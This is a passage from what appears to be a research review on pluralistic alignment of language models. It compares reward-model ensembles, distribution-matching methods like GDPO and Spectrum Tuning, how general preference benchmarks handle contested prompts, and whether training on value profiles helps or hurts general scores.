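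Halpern and colleagues tested the procedure with Llama-3-8B on four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 judgments per pair. Three contained human judgments, and the fourth used scores from other models. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single model, which picks the majority's choice on every pair. When judgments split 70 to 30, that model has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. Ensembles of two to four models had lower errors than the single model on held-out prompts in all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

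The single model in that comparison can only cast one vote, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability and can express a 70 percent share on its own. The results therefore show that a few voting models can represent disagreement better than one, but not that the ensemble predicts vote shares better than an ordinary reward model would.

Halpern and colleagues didn't report accuracy, because they aimed to match vote shares and had no annotator identities to check individual predictions against. They also didn't train chatbots on the reward models and measure a win rate. In theory, the weighted vote of a perfectly calibrated ensemble always agrees with the majority. If the ensemble's predicted share is off by 10 points, it can pick the minority's answer only where the majority has 60 percent or less.

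The loss depends on how a developer uses the ensemble. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy on each reward model. The system can then show users all the policies' answers, choose the policy that suits a particular user, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Drawing at random incurs the loss from matching calculated above, while choosing the right policy for each user avoids it.

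For random draws to match the population, each policy must also consistently follow its reward model. Suppose each of two reward models scores its preferred answer one point above the other answer, and the starting model finds both answers equally likely. At β = 1, each policy gives its preferred answer only 73 percent of the time, so a mixture that draws the policy preferring X 70 percent of the time produces X only 59 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the mixture produces X almost 70 percent of the time. Strong optimization therefore preserves the split here, although it causes preference collapse with a single reward model.

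Even perfect pairwise calibration doesn't identify which answers people like best. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers 1-2-3 and the other half ranks them 3-2-1. In a second population, half rank them 2-1-3 and half rank them 3-1-2. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so an ensemble that fits one also fits the other. But answer 1 is the favorite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second. An ensemble could reproduce every vote share and still lead to a policy that half the time gives an answer that is nobody's favorite. To rule this out, developers would need to ask people to rank the answers or pick the best of several.

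### Training a policy to match a group

A developer can also train the policy to match a population directly. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, propose a method called Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which splits an answer into two steps. The model first states a belief, such as "somewhat good job" in reply to a question about a government's performance. It then writes a response that expresses the belief. The probability of a response y is

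π(y) = sum over beliefs b of P(b) · P(y given b).

Training uses a separate loss for each step. The first brings the model's belief probabilities close to the group's actual shares. The second is the DPO loss, computed with the belief held fixed. A response that praises the government can therefore be preferred when the belief is favorable and rejected when it isn't, without the two comparisons pulling the model in opposite directions.

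Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on survey questions about global issues, which GPT-3.5 had turned into short dialogues. They trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distribution of each model's beliefs and that of the country's survey answers. This distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. Pythia-2.8B, the larger of their two base models, gave these results for the United States:

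| Training | Distance from the survey answers | Responses that express the stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 47% |
| DPO | 0.352 | 47% |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 58% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, had already brought it fairly close to the survey, but ordinary DPO then moved it much further away. During DPO training, the model increasingly favored responses that matched majority beliefs, and its scores for minority responses fell further behind the scores for the alternatives. Under GDPO, scores for both majority and minority responses rose relative to the alternatives. GDPO also had the smallest distance in the other two countries and on a set of movie reviews where the star rating served as the belief.

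Yao and colleagues reported neither a win rate nor a score on a general benchmark, so the effect on these shared measures is unknown. One of their survey questions illustrates how sampling could reduce agreement with respondents. Asked about the European Union's response to climate change, 56 percent of respondents chose "somewhat good job", and the other options received 24, 8, 6 and 6 percent. A model that always gives the most common opinion agrees with 56 percent of respondents, while one that samples opinions in these proportions agrees with 38 percent on average. Since GDPO produces the belief as a separate step, a developer could avoid this loss by always choosing the most probable belief, though Yao and colleagues didn't test that.

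### Spectrum Tuning

GDPO needs a target distribution for each group, and Yao and colleagues trained a new model for each one. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to infer the right distribution from a description or a few examples. They gathered more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including one person's replies to a survey, poems in a given form, and draws from a deck of cards.

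Each training text describes a task and then lists many answers in random order, and the model learns to predict only the answers. It has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching each possible answer's probability to how often that answer occurs. For each later answer, it can also use the earlier ones to narrow down what this person or process tends to produce. Training for one pass through the data with the usual next-word loss doesn't reward the model for giving the most common answer more probability than its actual share.

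Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to three pretrained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the results with the original pretrained models and with each developer's instruction-tuned version, which had the usual chat assistant training. On seven held-out datasets, mostly of human opinions and ratings, the instruction-tuned models were further from the target distribution than the pretrained models in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning improved on the pretrained models in 10 comparisons, matched them in 10 and did worse in one. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance Yao and colleagues used) was 0.228 for the instruction-tuned models, 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning.

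Another of their tests separates learning a distribution from sampling it. The models received some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model rates most probable, while the loss and the calibration error also depend on the probabilities it assigns. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

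| Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |

The three versions are almost equally good at picking the most likely answer, but the instruction-tuned model is far too confident in its choice. Here, a much better estimate of the spread did not reduce accuracy.

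The results on chat are less clear. When the models predicted which of two chatbots' answers a particular user had preferred, Spectrum Tuning was less accurate than instruction tuning for Gemma (38.6 against 44.6 percent), more accurate for Qwen (51.4 against 46.3 percent), and about equally accurate for Llama. On general capability tests, the Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as the pretrained models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones.

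Sorensen and colleagues asked for 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with many correct solutions, giving only a description of the task. The Spectrum-tuned models averaged 36.7 different valid answers, compared with 11.7 for the instruction-tuned models. But a single answer from an instruction-tuned model was more likely to be valid, so someone who asks only once may still be better off with that model.

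Sorensen and colleagues expect instruction-tuned models to be better at giving one response that people prefer, but they didn't measure a chat win rate. They say this goal may be "fundamentally in tension" with matching distributions. Their experiments can't settle this, because the Spectrum-tuned models never had the chat training that the instruction-tuned models received. A variant that started from the instruction-tuned models reached the same average divergence of 0.069, so earlier chat training doesn't prevent a model from learning to match distributions. They didn't test whether that variant remained as good at chat.

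## Do general preference benchmarks measure what most people prefer?

Scores on aggregate preference benchmarks agree well with people's overall rankings of chatbots. They are much weaker evidence of what people prefer on prompts where people disagree, partly because benchmark designers tend to avoid such prompts.

### How the scores are made

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what users asked an early demonstration chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers by giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

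The judge likes long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that asking the baseline model for concise or detailed answers moved its score from 22.9 to 64.3 percent. They corrected for this by fitting the judge's choices with

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term).

The first term is the model's general lead over the baseline, the second depends on the difference in length, and the third allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same two requests moved the baseline's score only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Length still has some effect on corrected scores. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved a small model's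 corrected score from 23 to 29 percent, a larger difference than Janus's four-point lead over LLaMA 3 8B Instruct.

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 8.99 for GPT-4, which leaves little room to distinguish today's strongest models. The test can still compare the small models that most pluralism experiments use.

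In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot site. They had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, including technical accuracy and a specific, unambiguous request. They then discarded prompts with fewer than six, along with whole topics that scored poorly, such as flirty texting, and sampled 500 of the rest. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's on a five-point scale, once in each order, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into a win rate.

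Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the site that supplied those prompts, and its judges are human. A user types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a Bradley-Terry model, adjusted for style, turns the votes into scores. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for November 16 to 22, 2026, with 1527 points. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488.

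On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The leader should therefore win about 53 percent of votes against the seventh model and 56 percent against the 22nd. A result this close could mean that nearly everyone finds the two models about equally good, or that users are divided into two camps of similar size. The score can't distinguish these cases, for the same reason that a pooled reward model can't.

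*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models instead of chatbots. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the model is right if it scores the chosen answer higher. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues looked for pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug in the other. Of the 2,985 prompts in the four main sections, 1,431 concern math or code and 740 concern safety. Older preference datasets together count half as much as each main section. On such datasets, disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 60 to 70 percent.

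*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The highest reward model score it lists is 84.1 percent. Malik and colleagues deliberately tested correctness instead of agreement with human preferences, which they considered subjective. They also kept the safety prompts conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do.

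The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one right answer over another. This tests whether the model treats equally good answers alike, not whether it recognizes that people are divided. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses both versions of RewardBench but leaves out Ties because a judge in its tests must choose a single best response.

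### How closely the scores track human votes

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 chatbots with Arena's. The length correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Li and colleagues compared only 20 leading models and found lower correlations with Arena, of 0.93 for Arena-Hard, 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.90 for MT-Bench. These are probably lower partly because similar models are harder to rank. Arena is also an imperfect standard, because its voters choose to take part and, as Dubois and colleagues note, may focus more on surface features than on facts.

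A judge can rank chatbots correctly while making many mistakes on particular prompts, because they partly cancel out. Zheng and colleagues therefore also checked individual judgments. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers to the MT-Bench questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent.

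A judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If every comparison split people 89 to 11, two random people would agree about 80 percent of the time, but a judge that always chose the majority's answer would agree with 89 percent of people. GPT-4's 85 percent agreement is therefore consistent with usually following the majority. However, this figure is somewhat inflated because it leaves out comparisons on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed.

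Agreement also depended on how different the chatbots were, ranging from about 70 percent when they were similar to nearly 100 percent when one was far better. Experiments on pluralistic training often compare two versions of the same model, which are likely to be similar in quality, so the judge may be less reliable there than the headline figure suggests.

Judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with taste. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, using the Arena-Hard judging prompt, was right only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Stronger judge models should make fewer such mistakes, but better reasoning doesn't determine which of two acceptable answers people like more.

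Individual choices remain hard to predict. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on Anthropic's dataset of choices between chatbot responses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none reached 0.74 using the text alone. Adding simple measurements, such as the response's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84.

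A reward model with a high benchmark score may not lead to a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. The scores predict the results of full RLHF training less reliably, and a reward model built on a different model family from the policy can do much worse than its score suggests.

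### How many prompts divide people?

None of these benchmarks includes a count of contested prompts, but the MT-Bench votes allow a rough estimate for that test. Excluding ties, two people judging the same comparison disagreed 19 percent of the time. If every disagreement came from evenly split comparisons, 38 percent of comparisons would be evenly split and the rest unanimous. If disagreement were spread equally, every comparison would split about 89 to 11. The chatbots in that study ranged from very weak to very strong, so people would probably disagree more often about two strong ones.

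*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) counted disagreements in two datasets built mainly from real user requests. It called a pair of responses divisive if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them felt strongly. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, 39 percent of pairs were divisive. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five, 24 percent were. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

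Most of these disagreements were not about moral or political values. Zhang and colleagues recorded the causes of disagreement in samples of divisive pairs, often finding several per pair. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting, unclear requests and taste in creative writing were also common causes. People disagreed about whether to refuse a request in only 5 percent of the MultiPref sample and 4 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, although in MultiPref they also often disagreed about how to refuse.

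AlpacaEval's length correction stops a model from winning merely by writing more, but it also removes answer length from the score, which is one of the things people most often disagree about. A model that learned which users want short answers would get little credit for it.

Open-ended requests are common too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered real conversations down to 37,426 short requests and classified 26,070 of them, or 70 percent, as having many acceptable answers. People may like several answers to such a request equally, but when 25 people compared pairs of responses to 50 of these prompts, they often disagreed. Arena-Hard's filter for specific, technical requests probably removes many open-ended prompts.

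### What judges do when people disagree

Zhang and colleagues ran the Arena-Hard judging prompt on pairs with different levels of agreement and recorded how often the judge named a winner instead of a tie.

| Annotators' judgments | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
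| Disagree | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagree, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. That is sometimes correct, since a response that three of four people prefer should win a test of majority preference. But if two people strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, there is no majority, and the result depends on the judge's own tendencies.

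Those habits favor some ways of handling disagreement over others. On pairs where people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. It also preferred refusals that suggested a solution to those that only said the model couldn't help. On unclear requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant. A model trained to present a range of answers could therefore score higher with this judge than one trained to ask first, even if users liked both equally.

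Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models also fail to distinguish divisive pairs of responses from agreed ones, because the gap between a pair's two scores doesn't show whether annotators disagreed. They then trained a reward model with a version of distributional preference learning that also used how strongly annotators felt and how often they called a tie. When given a divisive pair and an agreed one from MultiPref, this model ranked the divisive pair as more divisive 62 percent of the time. It predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary model (66.4 against 66.3 percent), so recognizing disagreement did not make it worse at predicting the more popular response.

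Jiang and colleagues compared scores from language models, reward models and judges with the average of 25 human ratings per response. The correlations were lower for responses of similar quality and for responses that people disagreed about. Some of this drop would occur even with a good judge, because small errors can change the order of responses with nearly the same average rating. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the work's better-known claim that chatbots' answers are all alike, but their three objections concern the variety of the answers, not the ratings.

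### Benchmark scores and social judgments in 24 reward models

A high RewardBench score could indicate good judgment on social questions even though the benchmark barely covers them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested this on 24 models with published RewardBench scores between 47.8 and 95.0. Thirteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were language models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can be converted into rewards.

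Some tests had labeled answers, such as a safe response to be chosen over an unsafe one, or an action that follows a social norm over one that breaks it. Others offered two continuations of a text, one that fit a stereotype and one that went against it. The table gives the rank correlation between RewardBench score and the result on each test.

| Result | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
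|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The negative figure for gender is weak evidence that better reward models are more sexist. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 7 percent of the time. The negative figure also comes from mixing dedicated reward models with DPO models, which were close to neutral on gender whatever their benchmark score. Among the dedicated reward models alone, the correlation is slightly positive and also within the range of chance. The better-supported finding is that RewardBench scores don't predict whether a model avoids gender stereotypes. In a wider pool of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype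 and none significantly preferred the opposite.

The correlations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base-model family. A high score may therefore reflect a reward model's family more than the effect of its preference training.

Averages can hide such differences within a single model. Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model, chose the option that went against the stereotype 57 percent of the time for race and 36 percent for gender, but its overall rate of 49 percent looks neutral.

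These tests don't measure majority opinion either. Researchers decided that avoiding the stereotype was the better choice, so a reward model that accurately learned a population's preferences might fail them if the population shared the stereotype. The study shows that a model that does well by one shared standard may not do well by another.

### What a higher score can establish

If a model's score rises by more than the noise, and the gain isn't due to length or the judge's other biases, its answers are probably better by a standard most people share, such as accuracy or following instructions. If the model has also improved at its pluralistic aim, the gain is evidence of convergence.

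But the gain can come entirely from uncontested prompts. Suppose 450 of a benchmark's 500 prompts are uncontested and 50 divide people, and a model starts with a 50 percent win rate on both. Pluralistic training raises its win rate to 55 percent on the uncontested prompts and lowers it to 20 percent on the contested ones. The overall score rises to 51.5 percent, even though the model does much worse by the common standard where people disagree.

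Conversely, a model could learn to give each side of a dispute the answer it wants without any change in its general benchmark score, since only a test of personal preference would detect that improvement.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. They used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, another benchmark with a language model as judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Without such prompts, the score would better measure the qualities people agree on, but it would contain even less information about the qualities they dispute. Disputed qualities need a separate score, based on several human judgments per prompt, that shows how people divide and which of them the model's answer satisfies.

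## Does training on many value profiles raise or lower general benchmark scores?

Experiments have found both gains and losses. Janus, a chatbot that Lee and colleagues trained on value profiles, beat similar models on general benchmarks, while the personalized reward models that Dong and colleagues tested lost accuracy. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Janus's gain may have come more from well-written training answers than from the variety of values behind them. A pooled model also lost more accuracy than the personalized reward models on the same data, so their loss was not specific to personalization.

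### How Janus learned from value profiles

In 2024, most chatbots with public weights had been trained with one generic system message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Lee and colleagues found that these models were poor at following a message that described a particular user, so they built a dataset to train models to do this. They took about 66,000 instructions from five existing preference datasets and wrote 107 values by hand, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Using these values as examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generated three new sets of values for each instruction. It then turned each set into a system message and wrote a matching answer, for a total of 197,000 message-answer pairs.

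One instruction is to write a Python function that determines which of two strings is longer. One of its system messages describes a reader who knows basic programming and wants several solutions, so the answer gives a one-line function and then a more informative version.

Janus started as Mistral 7B, a model that could continue text but had no training as an assistant. It learned by imitating GPT-4 Turbo's answers, without comparing better answers with worse ones. Lee and colleagues also made a version with an added round of DPO. *SyRuP* (2026), a later method that uses the same data, explains that the rejected answer in each DPO pair follows a different system message for the same instruction. The rejected answer is not a bad one, and a model could identify the preferred answer only by using the system message in the prompt.

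| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 7.6 | 17.9 |
| Janus | 26.9 | 7.7 | 20.9 |

Chance could account for part of Janus's lead over LLaMA 3 8B Instruct. If each prompt is either a win or a loss, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a score near 25 percent on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and about 1.8 points for a score near 20 percent on Arena-Hard's 500. (The Arena-Hard lead is 3.0 points, which the study's introduction misprints as 0.3.) The MT-Bench lead amounts to one extra point on one answer in ten. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, Janus's lead over Mistral 7B Instruct, which has the same base model, is far too large to be chance.

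Janus also did well at what it was trained to do. On the profile test, human judges preferred its answers to those of Mistral 7B Instruct in 75 percent of comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 71 percent and GPT-4 in 58 percent. It did not become less safe by the measure Lee and colleagues used, a standard test of toxic output. Its toxicity probability was 6 percent, compared with 12 percent for LLaMA 3 8B Instruct.

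### What the ablation isolates

Comparing finished chatbots can't show what caused a gain, because they differ in too many ways. Lee and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the training to see what each contributes. The four versions below share a base model and a set of instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training answers for all of them. It wrote the "generally helpful" answers using generic system messages borrowed from other chatbots, which don't describe a particular user.

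| System message in training | Answers in training | Profile test (out of 5) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Generic | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Written for value profiles | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Value profiles | Written for value profiles | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The two versions without system messages differ only in their answers, and the profile-specific answers raise the MT-Bench score by 0.20. The gain is 0.21 between the two versions with system messages. The profile-test score also rises in both comparisons, which suggests convergence.

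The gain of 0.2 is small, though, equal to one extra point on one answer in five. Adding a generic message that contains nothing about anyone's values raised the score by 0.12, so a gain more than half as large can occur without any pluralism. Lee and colleagues report one score per version, so it is hard to say how much of the gain would recur in a second training run.

Adding the value profiles as system messages raised the MT-Bench score by 0.13, about as much as adding generic messages did, so telling the model whose values it was serving had no clear benefit beyond that of having a message at all. The part of the MT-Bench gain that is specific to pluralistic training seems to come from the answers rather than the system messages. On the profile test, the profiles added 0.16, while generic messages added nothing.

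### Why the answers may have been better for everyone

GPT-4 Turbo may simply write better answers when it gets more detailed instructions. Hardly anyone would object to many of the 107 starting values, such as accuracy, clarity, practical examples and admitting mistakes. Lee and colleagues also included a harmlessness value in each system message as a safeguard. An answer that meets four such requirements is likely to please most readers, whoever it was written for.

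It would help to test this explanation by training a model on answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote under a single detailed message asking for accuracy, clarity and useful examples. If that model also scored about 7.7 on MT-Bench, the detail would be responsible rather than the diversity of values. The ablation doesn't include such a model. Lee and colleagues did train a model with one profile per instruction instead of three, and it scored 4.14 on the profile test instead of 4.17. Seeing how different people would want the same question answered therefore added little, at least on that test.

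Longer answers may also contribute to the higher scores. On the profile test, Janus's answers were longer on average than those of Mistral 7B Instruct or GPT-4 Turbo. Janus still leads on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, but MT-Bench has no such correction, and it was the only general benchmark used in the ablation.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote Janus's training answers and also judges AlpacaEval, so Janus's lead over other chatbots could come from sounding like the judge. This explains the ablation results less well, because all four versions imitate GPT-4 Turbo. A bias toward the judge's own style could explain the differences between them only if it were stronger for the style GPT-4 Turbo adopts under detailed instructions.

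Janus's lead over LLaMA 3 8B Instruct is unlikely to come from its base model, Mistral 7B, which was probably the weaker of the two. Before any assistant training, Mistral 7B scored 2.23 on the profile test and LLaMA 3 8B scored 2.54. When Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on the Janus data, the resulting model beat Janus on four of the test's five parts.

The most important limit is that few of the values would require an answer that most people reject. Some values conflict, such as formal and informal or brief and lengthy, but a math problem has the same solution in either style. Janus is good evidence that a model can learn to adapt its manner and level of difficulty without becoming worse in general, but much weaker evidence about users who want opposite things on a political question or disagree about whether the model should answer at all.

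Training on many profiles also did not make Janus match the spread of opinion in a population. Lee and colleagues compared its answers to multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality with those of people in the United States and Japan. Janus was further from the human distributions than the base Mistral 7B was, but the increase in distance was only half as large as for Mistral 7B Instruct.

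### Later work on value profiles

Several later studies report large gains by the users' own standards. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025) trained LLaMA-2 and Qwen models with DPO on comparisons that reflect different groups' values, and raised its measure of preference alignment from about 27 percent to between 78 and 89 percent. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few basic reward functions and estimates the weights from ten of the user's responses. In human evaluations, the personalized answers won 67 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers.

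These results support pluralistic training, but one user's preference for an answer tailored to her doesn't show whether other people would like it too. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) argues that evaluation has to cover both shared values and individual satisfaction, and notes that benchmarks for individual satisfaction remain limited.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether it matters which values a model sees. They used 152 profiles from a nationally representative survey, which describe people by Schwartz values, a standard list in psychology that includes security and achievement. For each of 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict, their method picks out the user's relevant values and then adapts the answer to them. This worked better than giving the model the user's full profile or demographic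 group, though the gains varied with the user's priorities.

That finding may help explain Janus's success. GPT-4 Turbo invented each of Janus's profiles for a particular instruction, so the values in it were relevant to that instruction. A real user's profile would contain much that is irrelevant to a given request, and a model that applied all of it could give a worse answer by anyone's standard.

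### Eight approaches to conflicting preferences

Dong and colleagues studied reward models on data with far more conflict. They compared eight approaches, including two baselines that don't personalize: an existing reward model with no further training and one trained on pooled data. Of the other six, one trains a separate reward model for each user, one (the conditional model) puts a user ID in front of the prompt, one infers a vector from a user's choices, one trains a small module to predict choices from a few examples, one shows a language model three similar past choices, and one learns a vector for each user alongside a score for a generic user.

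They used three datasets. TL;DR contains human judgments of Reddit summaries, Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users, and P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style. The table shows how often three of the approaches correctly predicted users' choices with the largest training sets.

| Dataset | Pairs on which any users disagree | Pooled model | Separate models | Vector per user plus generic user |
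|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |

The last method had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, up to 6 points above separate models, because it also learns from what users have in common. But for the Personal-LLM user who agrees least with the majority, it was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for that user's own model.

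Some of the other methods barely personalized. On P-SOUPS, the conditional model was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The module that predicts from a few examples did about as badly there, but on Personal-LLM it reached 83 percent for new users with only 30 comparisons from each, compared with 85 percent for separate models with full data on the same users.

### Where the "personalization tax" comes from

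To measure side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench and trained it further on each dataset. They report detailed results for three methods. All figures below are percentages of correct choices.

| Data and method | Users' own choices | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 51 to 65 | 92 | 84 | 96 | 60 |
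| TL;DR, pooled | 63 | 87 | 83 | 95 | 58 |
| TL;DR, conditional | 66 | 93 | 83 | 97 | 61 |
| TL;DR, separate | 65 | 93 | 84 | 97 | 62 |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 73 | 83 | 75 | 91 | 47 |
| Personal-LLM, conditional | 72 | 83 | 75 | 91 | 47 |
| Personal-LLM, separate | 77 | 88 | 83 | 94 | 55 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 49 | 70 | 58 | 65 | 49 |
| P-SOUPS, conditional | 50 | 70 | 54 | 74 | 39 |
| P-SOUPS, separate | 66 | 82 | 77 | 76 | 58 |

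The detailed results are less damaging to personalization than the headline decline of up to 20 percent on safety and reasoning. On P-SOUPS, separate models lost 20 points in ordinary chat, but only 10 in safety and 7 in reasoning. The pooled and conditional models had the largest fall in safety, at 22 points, and neither predicted users' choices better than chance.

On all three datasets, separate models beat the pooled model in every RewardBench category and predicted users' choices better. This is convergence if pluralistic training is compared with pooled training from the same starting point, and separate models are a Pareto improvement on these measures. The "tax" appears only when they are compared with the model before further training. The pooled model may have lost more partly because it trained longer, since it learns from everyone's comparisons while each separate model learns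 from one person's.

Contradictory labels may be another cause. In P-SOUPS, each simulated user agrees with the majority's choice only 51 to 59 percent of the time, so the labels are almost random to a model that isn't told which user is choosing. The best fit to random labels gives both answers the same score. Training toward equal scores may have shrunk score differences the model had learned earlier, including those between right and wrong answers. The pooled model's results of 58 percent in reasoning and 49 percent in difficult chat, where guessing would get 50, would be consistent with this.

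Separate models don't face this contradiction, because each simulated user is perfectly consistent, but they still lost accuracy. Differences in taste probably explain part of the loss in chat, since a reward model for someone who wants brief, expert answers should sometimes reject the friendly, detailed answer that RewardBench counts as correct. In safety and reasoning, forgetting is a more likely cause. The P-SOUPS pairs differ in expertise, detail and style, so training on them does little to teach a model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones or correct reasoning from mistakes.

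Ordinary preference training can also lower general benchmark scores. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measured general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and math in models tuned on a standard set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on a selected subset of the comparisons preserved the base model's general abilities and aligned the model as well as training on all of them did. The choice of comparisons can therefore determine how much general ability a model loses, even when the training isn't meant to personalize it.

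On TL;DR, the only dataset with human choices, the separate models' scores did not fall in any category. However, these models predicted the annotators' choices no better than the reward model had before further training. This is the clearest case of no effect, but it doesn't show what would happen with human users who strongly disagree. The RewardBench results don't include the most accurate method, so it remains unknown whether that method's score for a generic user protects general accuracy.

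### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer should handle disagreement between raters. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person used a five-point scale to rate five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they disagreed in 85 percent of cases.

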